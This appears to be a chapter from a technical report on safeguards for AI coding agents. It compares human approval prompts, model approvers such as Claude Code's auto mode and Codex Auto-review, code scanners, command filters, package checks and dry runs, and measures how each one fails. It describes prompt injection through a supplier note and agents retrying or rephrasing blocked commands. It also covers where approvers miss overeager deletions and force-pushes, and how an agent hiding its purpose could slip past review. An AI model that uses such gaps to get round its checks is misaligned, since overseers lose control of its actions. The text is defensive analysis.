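**Approving a plan.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user can then review each edit or let the agent proceed in auto mode. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request or an unwanted approach. The cleanup plan would probably read "find accounts with no login for three years and delete them", which is what the employee wanted. The agent makes the mistake later, when it writes code to handle empty fields. A reviewer could catch it in the plan only if the plan mentioned accounts without a login date.

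If a person were asked to approve only irreversible actions, a session of 250 calls would produce about two prompts, at the 0.8% rate that Claude estimated for Anthropic's API sample. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The engineer shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. Such a filter still has to recognise irreversible actions, which it couldn't do from the text `python cleanup.py` alone.

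**Adding a second approver.** Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey required additional human review for high-risk changes. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, between them. They would catch fewer if both saw the same uninformative prompt, or if each relied on the other to read it. A second approver is more valuable if they know something the first doesn't. For the cleanup, that would be whoever maintains the login records and knows why some are empty.

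### Stating the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when the approval prompt contains more of the relevant facts. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, and the request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

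Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
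| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could be anywhere from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of 4. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of those prompts.

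The better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, a hundred would take 55 minutes, and people would surely start skimming long before the end. Half the requests in this study were bad, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare. A detailed prompt therefore makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Why people should still approve high-stakes changes

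Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches cloud infrastructure or live services, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

There are good reasons for this advice. A person may know things that appear nowhere in the session, such as a colleague's plans for a server or the meaning of an empty field, and can call the owner of the data before approving. But none of these experiments tested a responsible engineer reading a few prompts about a system they know well, so the advice rests more on judgement than on data. It also asks people to do a different task from the one Anthropic's testers did. An organisation that keeps human approval for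 production but sends the approver two hundred prompts a day will probably get results close to the testers', and its log will record a named person's approval for every mistake.

### The account cleanup before a human approver

An ordinary approval prompt would show the employee the command `python cleanup.py` and perhaps the description "Delete accounts unused for three years". The description matches the request, so the employee would very likely approve the command. They could open the script first, but many people who ask for a cleanup like this can't read Python, and even those who can might easily miss the substituted date.

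The number of deletions wouldn't help much on its own. The employee doesn't know that the right answer is 1,200, so 1,500 looks just as plausible. They would need to see why the script had selected each group of accounts, as in this invented prompt:

```text
You asked:  delete the accounts that nobody has used for three years
Action:     run cleanup.py (this version only) on the PRODUCTION database
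Effect:     permanently delete 1,500 of 40,000 accounts
              1,200  last login more than three years ago
                300  no login date recorded
Undo:       no separate copy of these accounts exists
Check:      [open the list of accounts]  [open the script]
```

Even without knowing how to program, the employee could question the line about 300 accounts with no login date. They might still approve the action, assuming that no recorded login means no login. They could use the list to look up a few of the 300 accounts and find recent orders. A second approver from the team that runs the login system might know immediately whether the assumption is right.

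The harness would need the result of a dry run against the real table before it could show the employee this prompt.

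## Approval of each action by a second model

A model approver can check the two-hundredth command of a session as thoroughly as the first, without interrupting the user. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the model's catch rate stayed flat while people's fell. Anthropic says that auto mode, Claude Code's version of this check, is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code on every plan.

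### How auto mode decides

The user's rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first take effect before the model approver is involved, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

Anthropic sorts the remaining tool calls into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and whatever the user has explicitly allowed, all of which run unchecked. The harness ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as `python:*`, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the approver. The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which also run unchecked because the user can review them later in version control. Everything else goes to the approver, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. In the account cleanup, the agent could therefore write `cleanup.py` unchecked,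 but the approver would review the request to run it.

The approver, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again with a different final instruction and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage is slower and costs more, but only about one in twelve ordinary calls needs it.

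The instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as destroying data, disabling logs or running code from an untrusted source. The approver checks each action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised it. It has to judge what a command would actually do. If the agent tries to run a script it has written, the approver should evaluate the script itself, so it can tell much more about what `python cleanup.py` would do than a person looking at an ordinary prompt.

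### What the approver doesn't see

The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all of the agent's explanations, including its descriptions of commands, because an agent trying to finish a task can produce a persuasive reason why a deletion is safe. A sentence such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" might sway the decision even if it is wrong.

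The harness also removes tool output from the approver's input, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The approver never receives the page, so the page can't influence it directly, but the approver can still detect that the user never asked for this. A separate scan checks tool output before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

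Anthropic also tried giving the approver different inputs. The approver did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could see the agent's messages and the tool output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This design prevents the approver from checking where a fact came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the approver can't check whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The Makefile example has the same problem. The approver would see `make clean && make`, but if the Makefile was already in the project, its contents would reach the agent only as tool output, which the approver doesn't see. Anthropic has since given the approver some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard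 unsaved work in it.

### What follows a denial

When the approver blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the harness escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. After a false block, the agent therefore usually needs only one retry.

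Retries also give a harmful action more chances to be approved. Suppose an agent keeps proposing variants of a harmful command, and the approver misses each one 17% of the time, the rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions. If the decisions were independent, the chance that one variant got through before the third denial would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Decisions on similar commands are surely not independent, so the real figure should lie between 17% and 43%.

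### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions that Codex's sandbox already permits run without review. When the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. The reviewer also decides on tool calls to outside services that would otherwise need the user's approval.

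| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without review | Reading, narrowly allowed commands, edits in the project | Whatever the sandbox and policy allow |
| Agent's visible messages | Hidden from the approver | Shown |
| Tool output | Hidden from the approver | Relevant parts shown |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
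| At the limit | Asks the user, or ends an unattended run | Interrupts the turn |

The Codex reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can open files and make other read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it.

The two companies have made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. Codex's reviewer is more likely to notice when a file or query result contradicts the agent's plan, but it is also more exposed to the agent's arguments and to instructions planted in the data. No published test compares the two designs using the same model and actions, so it is hard to know whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

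### The makers' measurements

Anthropic published these results for auto mode in March 2026, when the approver ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Dataset | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

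The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked. Anthropic accepted this because a check that stopped one in twelve harmless calls would be nearly as tiresome as asking the user for approval.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work, but also the least certain. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they would not include a mistake that nobody noticed, like the deletion of 300 customers with no login date.

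*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After these refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

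The Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions, but this isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17% because the cases were different and OpenAI's were synthetic. The reviewer missed 0.7% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

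Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the approver, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement evidently extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied, although the 7% figure includes results on those attacks.

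Another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, found no successful prompt injections against several Claude models in auto mode. But hardly any succeeded against the same models without an approver, so the approver had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on Codex succeeded much less often with Auto-review than with full access. The sandbox may explain part of that difference, and OpenAI has since changed the reviewer.

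Only Anthropic's regrading of flagged sessions measures harm in real use. It found harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the gap held at every severity level. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If it raised more false alarms in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even with the same amount of harm. The comparison also leaves out harmful actions that the user explicitly requested, so it might not count the account cleanup.

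### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver detected the danger (the command would delete something or change shared infrastructure) but wrongly classified the command as one the user had agreed to.

One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for merging). The agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server and can destroy other people's work. The request seemed to cover this, since force-pushing is one way to tidy a pull request, but the user hadn't mentioned it and may not have known it was possible. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the approver treated that one approval as standing permission.

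The approver's instructions already tell it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and not to take "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That isn't surprising, because almost every useful action goes a little beyond the user's literal words. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test hasn't mentioned opening files or installing a missing package, and an approver that required explicit consent for each step would block most of the work.

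Anthropic has added hard denials for some actions. The approver should block the agent from sending code or secrets to outside destinations even if the user asks for it, and the user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denials work for leaks because users rarely need to publish their own passwords. Such denials are harder to apply to deletion, which users request every day. Codex has the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, its reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

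### Why most blocks are false

Suppose that 1 tool call in 10,000 is harmful, and apply Anthropic's March rates to 10,000 calls:

- 9,999 harmless calls × 0.4% = about 40 false blocks
- 1 harmful call × 83% = 0.83 correct blocks on average

The second model would block about 40 harmless calls for each harmful call, and only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, about 1 call in 200 would have to be harmful.

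The calculation combines figures that aren't directly comparable. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work by Anthropic employees, the 83% comes from 52 selected overeager actions, and the 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. The true share could be ten times higher, but even then only about 17% of blocks would be correct.

An organisation can't tell from the number of denials in its logs whether the approver is stopping harmful actions, because some denials may be false blocks. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include at least one denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is doing real work, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. Someone would have to read a sample of the denials to find out whether the approver has stopped anything harmful there.

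The harness sends a denial back to the agent first because a person who received every block would see dozens of false alarms for each real one and would probably learn to approve the blocked actions without checking them.

### How independent the reviewer is

A second model provides some segregation of duties even if it resembles the first. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat approval as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Auto mode also withholds the agent's justifications from the approver, so the two work from different information.

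Two models from the same company presumably learned from much of the same data, so if one writes a script that replaces an empty date with the earliest possible date, the other may not flag it. A human author and reviewer would differ in more ways, because they have worked on different systems and with different people.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent and the approver make the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes 100 faulty scripts. An approver that independently misses 17% of faulty scripts lets 17 through, but one that always shares the agent's mistaken assumption lets all 100 through. Claude itself took the 52 overeager actions, so the 17% miss rate already includes any blind spots Claude has as both agent and approver, at least for actions that somebody noticed. Synthetic attacks measure these shared blind spots less well because the agent didn't choose the attacks.

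A second model may still make the same errors as the agent it checks, even if it is a different model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent's proposed changes with a separate judge model and with ordinary code. The code computes whatever the records can establish, such as dates and amounts, and the judge answers narrower questions, such as whether the user requested the action. In tests with airline bookings, four of six agents completed more tasks reliably with JevAct, and two completed fewer. These tests evaluated the whole system, so they don't show how much the separate judge contributed. *Think Before You Act* also cites research by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a judge of this type made errors that overlapped with those of ordinary language models.

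Letting the reviewer investigate may help more. OpenAI, which has a model review every pull request inside the company, found that the reviewer caught more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. Anthropic's approver got worse with extra material, but that material included the agent's own account of its work. A reviewer that opens the files itself can check the facts before approving.

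None of this protects much against an agent that hides its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### Willison's objection

When auto mode appeared, the software developer Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature". A language model may judge the same command differently on two occasions, and nobody can list in advance the commands it will always stop. Willison prefers a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

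Willison also found a gap in the default exceptions. Auto mode let the agent install any package listed in the project's requirements file. If that file doesn't specify an exact version of each package, an attacker who takes over a package can publish a malicious version and the agent will install it. Someone had attacked users of the software library LiteLLM this way on the morning Willison wrote.

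The usual reply is that users can have both a sandbox and a reviewing model. Anthropic notes that its sandbox and auto mode work independently and can be combined, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments at launch. Codex has the combination built in, because its reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

This is a good answer for most coding work, where the agent needs little beyond the project folder. The account cleanup can't stay inside a sandbox, so the customers' accounts still depend on the approver's judgement. Fixed rules aren't necessarily safer there, since a rule that always allows `python` would let the faulty script run every time.

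### The account cleanup before a model approver

In auto mode the approver would see the employee's request, the tool call that created `cleanup.py` and the command to run it. It wouldn't see the results of the agent's earlier queries, even if one had shown that 300 accounts have no login date.

The first stage would probably flag the action, since the script permanently deletes rows from a production database. In the second stage, the approver would check whether the user had authorised this. The employee did ask for deletion and named the accounts, and the script appears to delete just those, so the approver would quite likely allow it. But the employee agreed to delete 1,200 accounts, and the script deletes 1,500. This mistake would differ from the one with the pull request, where the user had never agreed to the dangerous step.

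Unlike most employees, a strong model can read Python. It might flag the line that replaces an empty date with the earliest possible one, because whether that line is correct depends on what an empty date means. But it can't determine from the code whether the line affects 300 accounts or none.

The approver might also block the script for another reason, such as nobody having told it that the agent may change the production database. The agent might then ask the employee to confirm that it should delete old accounts from production. The employee would say yes, giving explicit consent without either of them mentioning the 300 accounts. The approver would then have even less reason to object to the next attempt.

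Codex's reviewer can see relevant tool output, so it would have a better chance of catching the problem if the agent had counted the empty fields. It might also accept the agent's statement that accounts without a login date are old. In a system like JevAct, code could count the selected accounts that have no date, and the judge could then decide whether the employee had asked to delete those accounts. Someone would first have to think of that check. Otherwise, the approver would need to see the script's effects before deciding, as in Wu and colleagues' CAPER.

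## Vulnerability scanning of code that runs once

Unlike a model approver, a scanner with fixed rules gives the same result every time it checks the same code. Many software teams already run scanners before each release and could run them on an agent's scripts too. But most scanners look for weaknesses that an attacker could use later, while an agent's script may do all its damage the first time it runs.

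### What scanners take in and how long they take

The simplest kind of static analysis matches patterns. Semgrep, for example, checks the structure of source files against rules, such as one that flags every call to an unsafe function. Data-flow analysis follows a value through the program, for instance from a web form to a database query, and reports any path on which nothing checks the value. CodeQL does this by turning the program into a database and running queries on it.

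Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran both tools and a third, Infer, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects.

| Tool | What it takes in | Median time | Slow cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | Source files | 62 s | 5% of scans took over 395 s |
| CodeQL (2024 release) | A database extracted from the source | 5 s to build, 22 s to analyse | 5% of analyses took over 277 s |
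| Infer (2026 release) | A recording of the program's compilation | 20 s to record, 0.5 s to analyse | 10% of recordings took over 109 s |

Machine load and caching varied, so the table isn't a ranking of the tools. A ten-line script should take less time to scan than these files, but 62 seconds is longer than the median turn in Claude Code.

Each snapshot came from before or after a security fix. Tang and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot had more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. The result was between 49.5% and 52.6% for every tool, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is a hard test, since a fix may change only a few lines in a file that has other warnings, but the result suggests that the number of warnings is a poor indicator of whether code is safe.

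Dependency checking compares a list of the outside packages a program uses, with their versions, against a database of known flaws. It is a lookup, so it should be much faster than analysing the code, but it can't find a flaw that nobody has reported.

Secret detection searches text for credentials such as passwords and access tokens, usually by their format. A private key, for instance, starts with a standard header line. Meta offers a secret scanner for agents that can check inputs and outputs as well as code, which is useful because an agent's script can print a password that appears nowhere in its source. CAPER, the system from Wu and colleagues that runs a command in a sandbox before deciding on it, searches the output for credentials and tells the approver only what type it found. A secret scanner would probably miss a list of customers' names and addresses, because it has no standard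 format to search for.

### A vulnerability is different from a harmful action

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone may exploit later, whereas a harmful action does damage when it runs, even if nobody attacks. One common vulnerability is an injection flaw, in which a program pastes outside text into a database query, so that a person who supplies the right text can make the database carry out their instructions. This is serious on a public website, where strangers can keep trying, but it may never matter in a script that runs once on input from the employee who asked for it.

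Here are three invented versions of the account cleanup, each with what an imaginary scanner that finds every vulnerability and never raises a false alarm would report.

| Version of `cleanup.py` | Scan result | Effect of running it once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips accounts with no login date | Nothing | Deletes the right 1,200 accounts |
| The same, but pastes the employee's cutoff date into the query as text | Injection flaw | Deletes the right 1,200 accounts |
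| Treats an empty login date as very old | Nothing | Deletes 300 wrong accounts as well |

The agent wrote the third version. Replacing an empty date with `date.min` creates no security vulnerability, so the scanner correctly reports nothing. A rule that blocks any script the scanner flags would stop the second version, which does no harm, and allow the third.

Injection flaws can still matter in a script that runs once. If the cleanup pasted each customer's display name into a query, a customer could have chosen a name that the database would treat as an instruction the first time the script ran. The risk depends on who wrote the data, so a script that handles text from customers or web pages is worth scanning even if nobody will use it again.

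An organisation could write its own rule to catch the third version, for example that no script may treat a missing login date as an old one. General-purpose scanners don't come with such rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Semgrep caught 2 of 31 planted defects, many of which breached a project's own conventions. Semgrep accepts custom rules, but whoever writes this one must already know that a missing login date is ambiguous, and could also have told the agent so.

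Real scanners miss vulnerabilities too. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on 1,355 Python samples. Neither tool reported anything in 654 of them. A language model then looked for vulnerabilities in those 654 and tried to exploit them in a sandbox, with full or partial success in 95 (14.5%). The samples came from collections of risky or deliberately vulnerable code, so the 14.5% is not an estimate for everyday scripts. The same model also proposed the flaws and judged whether the exploits had worked.

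### CodeShield and scanning as the model writes

Meta designed the CodeShield scanner to be fast enough to check code as a model produces it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of three guards in an open-source system, along with a detector for attempts to override a model's instructions and a check on the agent's reasoning.

Meta's *CodeShield* describes a scanner that uses Semgrep rules and simpler text patterns to look for more than 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. A first pass takes under 100 milliseconds and is enough for about 90% of inputs. Anything suspicious goes to a more thorough pass, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. These delays are short enough for a harness to scan every script before running it.

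The published accuracy figures are older. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand and compared the labels with the results of the detector behind CodeShield. The detector found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of the code it flagged was insecure. These figures cover only vulnerabilities. CodeShield isn't meant to stop scripts that delete the wrong data, and it would presumably pass `cleanup.py`.

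### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

Command filters address harmful actions more directly. They compare each shell command with a list of patterns and allow it, block it or prompt the user. When Zhong and colleagues examined Codex, it had about 120 built-in rules in 4,700 lines of code. Of the 290 incident reports they collected, 52 involved a filter that misclassified a command's effect.

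One reason is that many commands have the same effect. A computer has several programs that can delete a file, and most programming languages have their own function for it, so a rule against one deletion command leaves the others available. An agent may get past such a rule without bad intentions, by trying another way to finish the task after the harness blocks its first command.

The same command can have different effects depending on its arguments, the files it reads and the folder it runs in. Adding rules can help with alternative commands, but a rule that checks only the text `python cleanup.py` can't distinguish a correct script from a faulty one.

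A filter also has to parse the command exactly as the shell will, and shell syntax is complicated. Claude Code's check for read-only commands once had a parsing flaw that an attacker could exploit by getting malicious text into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.93.

### CARE, a more careful command filter

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to make command filtering more reliable by analysing what a command does and which files it touches. CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, without running it, so that different spellings of the same command look alike. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

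- *s*₁ for the type of command, such as reading a file or gaining extra privileges
- *s*₂ for the files involved, where changing a system file scores higher than reading it
- *s*₃ for matches with 139 known risky patterns, most of them from public catalogues of attack techniques
- *s*₄ for suspicious structure, such as heavily nested commands

The total is 0.3*s*₁ + 0.3*s*₂ + 0.3*s*₃ + 0.1*s*₄. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is especially strong, and otherwise has a language model decide. In one example, an attack command scored 0.6 for its type and zero for everything else. The total was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so CARE passed the command to the model, which blocked it.

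In the main test, CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous commands (missing 24%) and blocked 3 of 329 safe ones (0.9%). It took 2.3 milliseconds on average and needed the language model for 23 commands. A language model that judged every command by itself missed 33% of the dangerous commands and blocked 11% of the safe ones.

Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them and miss 24, while blocking about 90 safe commands. The 90 may be too low, because the 0.9% false-block rate behind it comes from three wrongly blocked commands. On three other collections, which included harmless commands chosen because they look dangerous, CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe ones. At 8%, it would block about 800 safe commands instead of 90.

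Asking a language model to judge doubtful commands doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. With no filter, 75% succeeded. With CARE, which asked the model about doubtful commands, 52.5% succeeded, but only 37% did when CARE blocked every doubtful command instead. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the doubtful cases, which may be why it was too lenient.

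CARE checks one command at a time, without access to the user's request or the earlier steps. It would very likely allow `python cleanup.py`, an ordinary command that runs a file in the project folder. When Wu and colleagues tested CARE on commands that started harmful programs, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approver.

### Packages installed during a task

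Suppose the agent needs a library to connect to the accounts database and installs one with `pip install`, Python's usual command for installing packages. That one line can download thousands of lines of code that nobody at the company has read. Some packages run code during installation, with the same access as the agent, which here includes the production database.

Models sometimes invent package names, so an agent may install the wrong package. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that the same invented names recur often enough for attackers to predict them and register malicious packages under them.

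Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what agents do when a project's setup instructions point to a bad package. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings but nearly always missed an untrusted source, such as an unfamiliar package server. The harness mattered as much as the model. In one test, changing only the harness reduced the share of attacks caught from 10 out of 10 to 9 out of 30.

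Fixed rules work well here because a program can look up a package's name, source and version without knowing what the user intended. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Bagmar and Saraf built such a check to run before installation, and that it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. Scanning a package's contents is less reliable. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested scanners on 91 malicious agent add-ons containing instructions and helper scripts. The best existing scanner flagged 50, and the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none.

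**Pinned versions.** Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install. Pinning would have protected LiteLLM users from the malicious release, but it also keeps old flaws in place, and agents often pin old versions that they learned in training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of test runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, but they did not measure how many of those versions had known flaws.

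YUL, a tool built by Sharma and colleagues, checks each package against the public registry before the agent can add it to the project's dependencies. It blocks packages that don't exist or are outdated, and gives the agent a version to use in place of an outdated one. When the package was outdated, the agents then switched to the latest version in 93% of Opus runs and 96% of DeepSeek runs. In 11 runs, DeepSeek flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the recommended versions were newer than any the model recognized.

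An organisation can run a private package registry that holds only packages it has approved. This works only if the agent can't also install packages from elsewhere. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier attacks on Apple, Microsoft and others, in which someone published public packages with the same names as the companies' internal ones, and the companies' systems installed the public versions.

**Waiting periods.** Some teams refuse any release less than a few days old, hoping that someone else will discover a malicious one first. Willison wrote about the LiteLLM attack on the day it was discovered, so a short wait would probably have been enough in that case. But waiting delays security fixes, and YUL would reject the older version that a waiting period requires. A sensible compromise is to install the newest release that has passed the waiting period, except when a fix is urgent. Sharma and colleagues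 mention the delay but don't measure how many attacks waiting prevents.

Pins and waiting periods are hard to apply when an agent picks a package mid-task, because nobody has prepared a list. According to Willison, auto mode's exception for listed packages in March 2026 didn't cover packages the agent chose itself, and it stopped applying if the agent had edited the list during the session. For a routine job like the account cleanup, the company could install the database library in advance and block all other installations.

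### When a script is kept

A full scan becomes worthwhile if someone keeps the script. The employee might schedule `cleanup.py` to run every month, and a colleague might later add a web page where other staff can enter the cutoff date. Anyone who can reach the page could then exploit an injection flaw that was harmless on the first run. A scan that takes a few minutes is also easier to justify for a script that will run for years.

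Merging the script into the shared codebase would normally trigger the scan. Other ways of keeping it are easier to miss, such as scheduling it, copying it to a shared folder or saving it as a tool for the agent's later sessions. The harness could record a hash of each script it runs and require a scan when the same script appears in a second session.

Whoever reads the result should check that the scanner analysed the whole file. Semgrep reported success in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, but in 79% of them it had failed to parse some of the code or had timed out on a rule.

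## Dry runs that show an action's effects before they are kept

A dry run shows what an action would do while someone can still cancel it. For example, a person, a model and a scanner can all read `cleanup.py` without learning that 300 accounts have no login date. Running the script would reveal those accounts, but it would also delete them.

### Four kinds of dry run

Some tools can preview their own effects. Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files, has a `plan` command that lists the changes it would make without making any. According to its maker, HashiCorp, a user can save the plan and apply it later, and Terraform will then perform only the changes on the list. HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan "speculative". Applying the configuration later without a saved plan normally produces a new one, which may differ from the first. Kubernetes,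 a system for running programs across many machines, has a dry-run option in which the server checks a request as usual but doesn't store the result.

An action can be previewed only if someone has written a preview for it. `make -n clean` prints the commands listed under `clean` without running them, which would have shown that the Makefile deletes the source folder. But if the Makefile called a script, the preview would show only the script's name. The agent could add a preview option to `cleanup.py`, but the preview might not select the same accounts as the deletion.

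A language model can also predict the effects by reading the command and the files it uses. Ordinary code can too, if it has a good enough description of what the action would change. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes Sentinel, which keeps a graph of an organisation's people, documents and projects. Sentinel applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the result against seven rules. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and only the graph records that one of the three files is for HR and managers. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only the visible content. However, Wu and Gong built the graph along with the test, so it had none of the gaps found in a real company's records, such as an empty login date.

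The company can also run the script on a copy of the database, inspect the result, throw the copy away and run the script again on the original. The effects in the trial are real, but the second run may not match the first.

In a held run, the action runs only once, and the system keeps its changes apart from the original data until someone accepts them. Committing makes the changes permanent, and rolling back discards them.

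### Copy-on-write and snapshots

Copying a whole project before every command would be slow and would soon fill the disk. Copy-on-write avoids most of the copying:

1. The system creates a second folder whose files point to the same data on the disk as the originals.
2. When the agent reads a file it hasn't changed, it gets the original data.
3. When the agent changes a file, the system writes the new data somewhere else and points the agent's version there. The original stays as it was.
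4. When the agent deletes a file, the system only records that the file is missing from the agent's folder.
5. To commit, the system applies the differences to the original folder. To roll back, it deletes the second one.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) reports that, on a Mac, cloning a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB by sharing data between the original and the copy took 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 205 for an ordinary copy. Ten agents that each changed 25 files needed a total of 19.5 MB of disk space instead of 781 MB. The saving depends on the filesystem. On ext4, which many Linux computers use, files can't share data like this, so the same clone took 35 milliseconds and the full 78 MB.

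A snapshot is a saved state that the system can return to. If the system takes one after each command, it can undo the fifth command and keep the first four. OverlayFS, a standard Linux tool, keeps changes in a layer on top of the original files, and each snapshot freezes that layer and adds another. File operations get slower as layers accumulate, because the system may have to search all of them to find a file. When Zhong and colleagues tested OverlayFS, it couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots.

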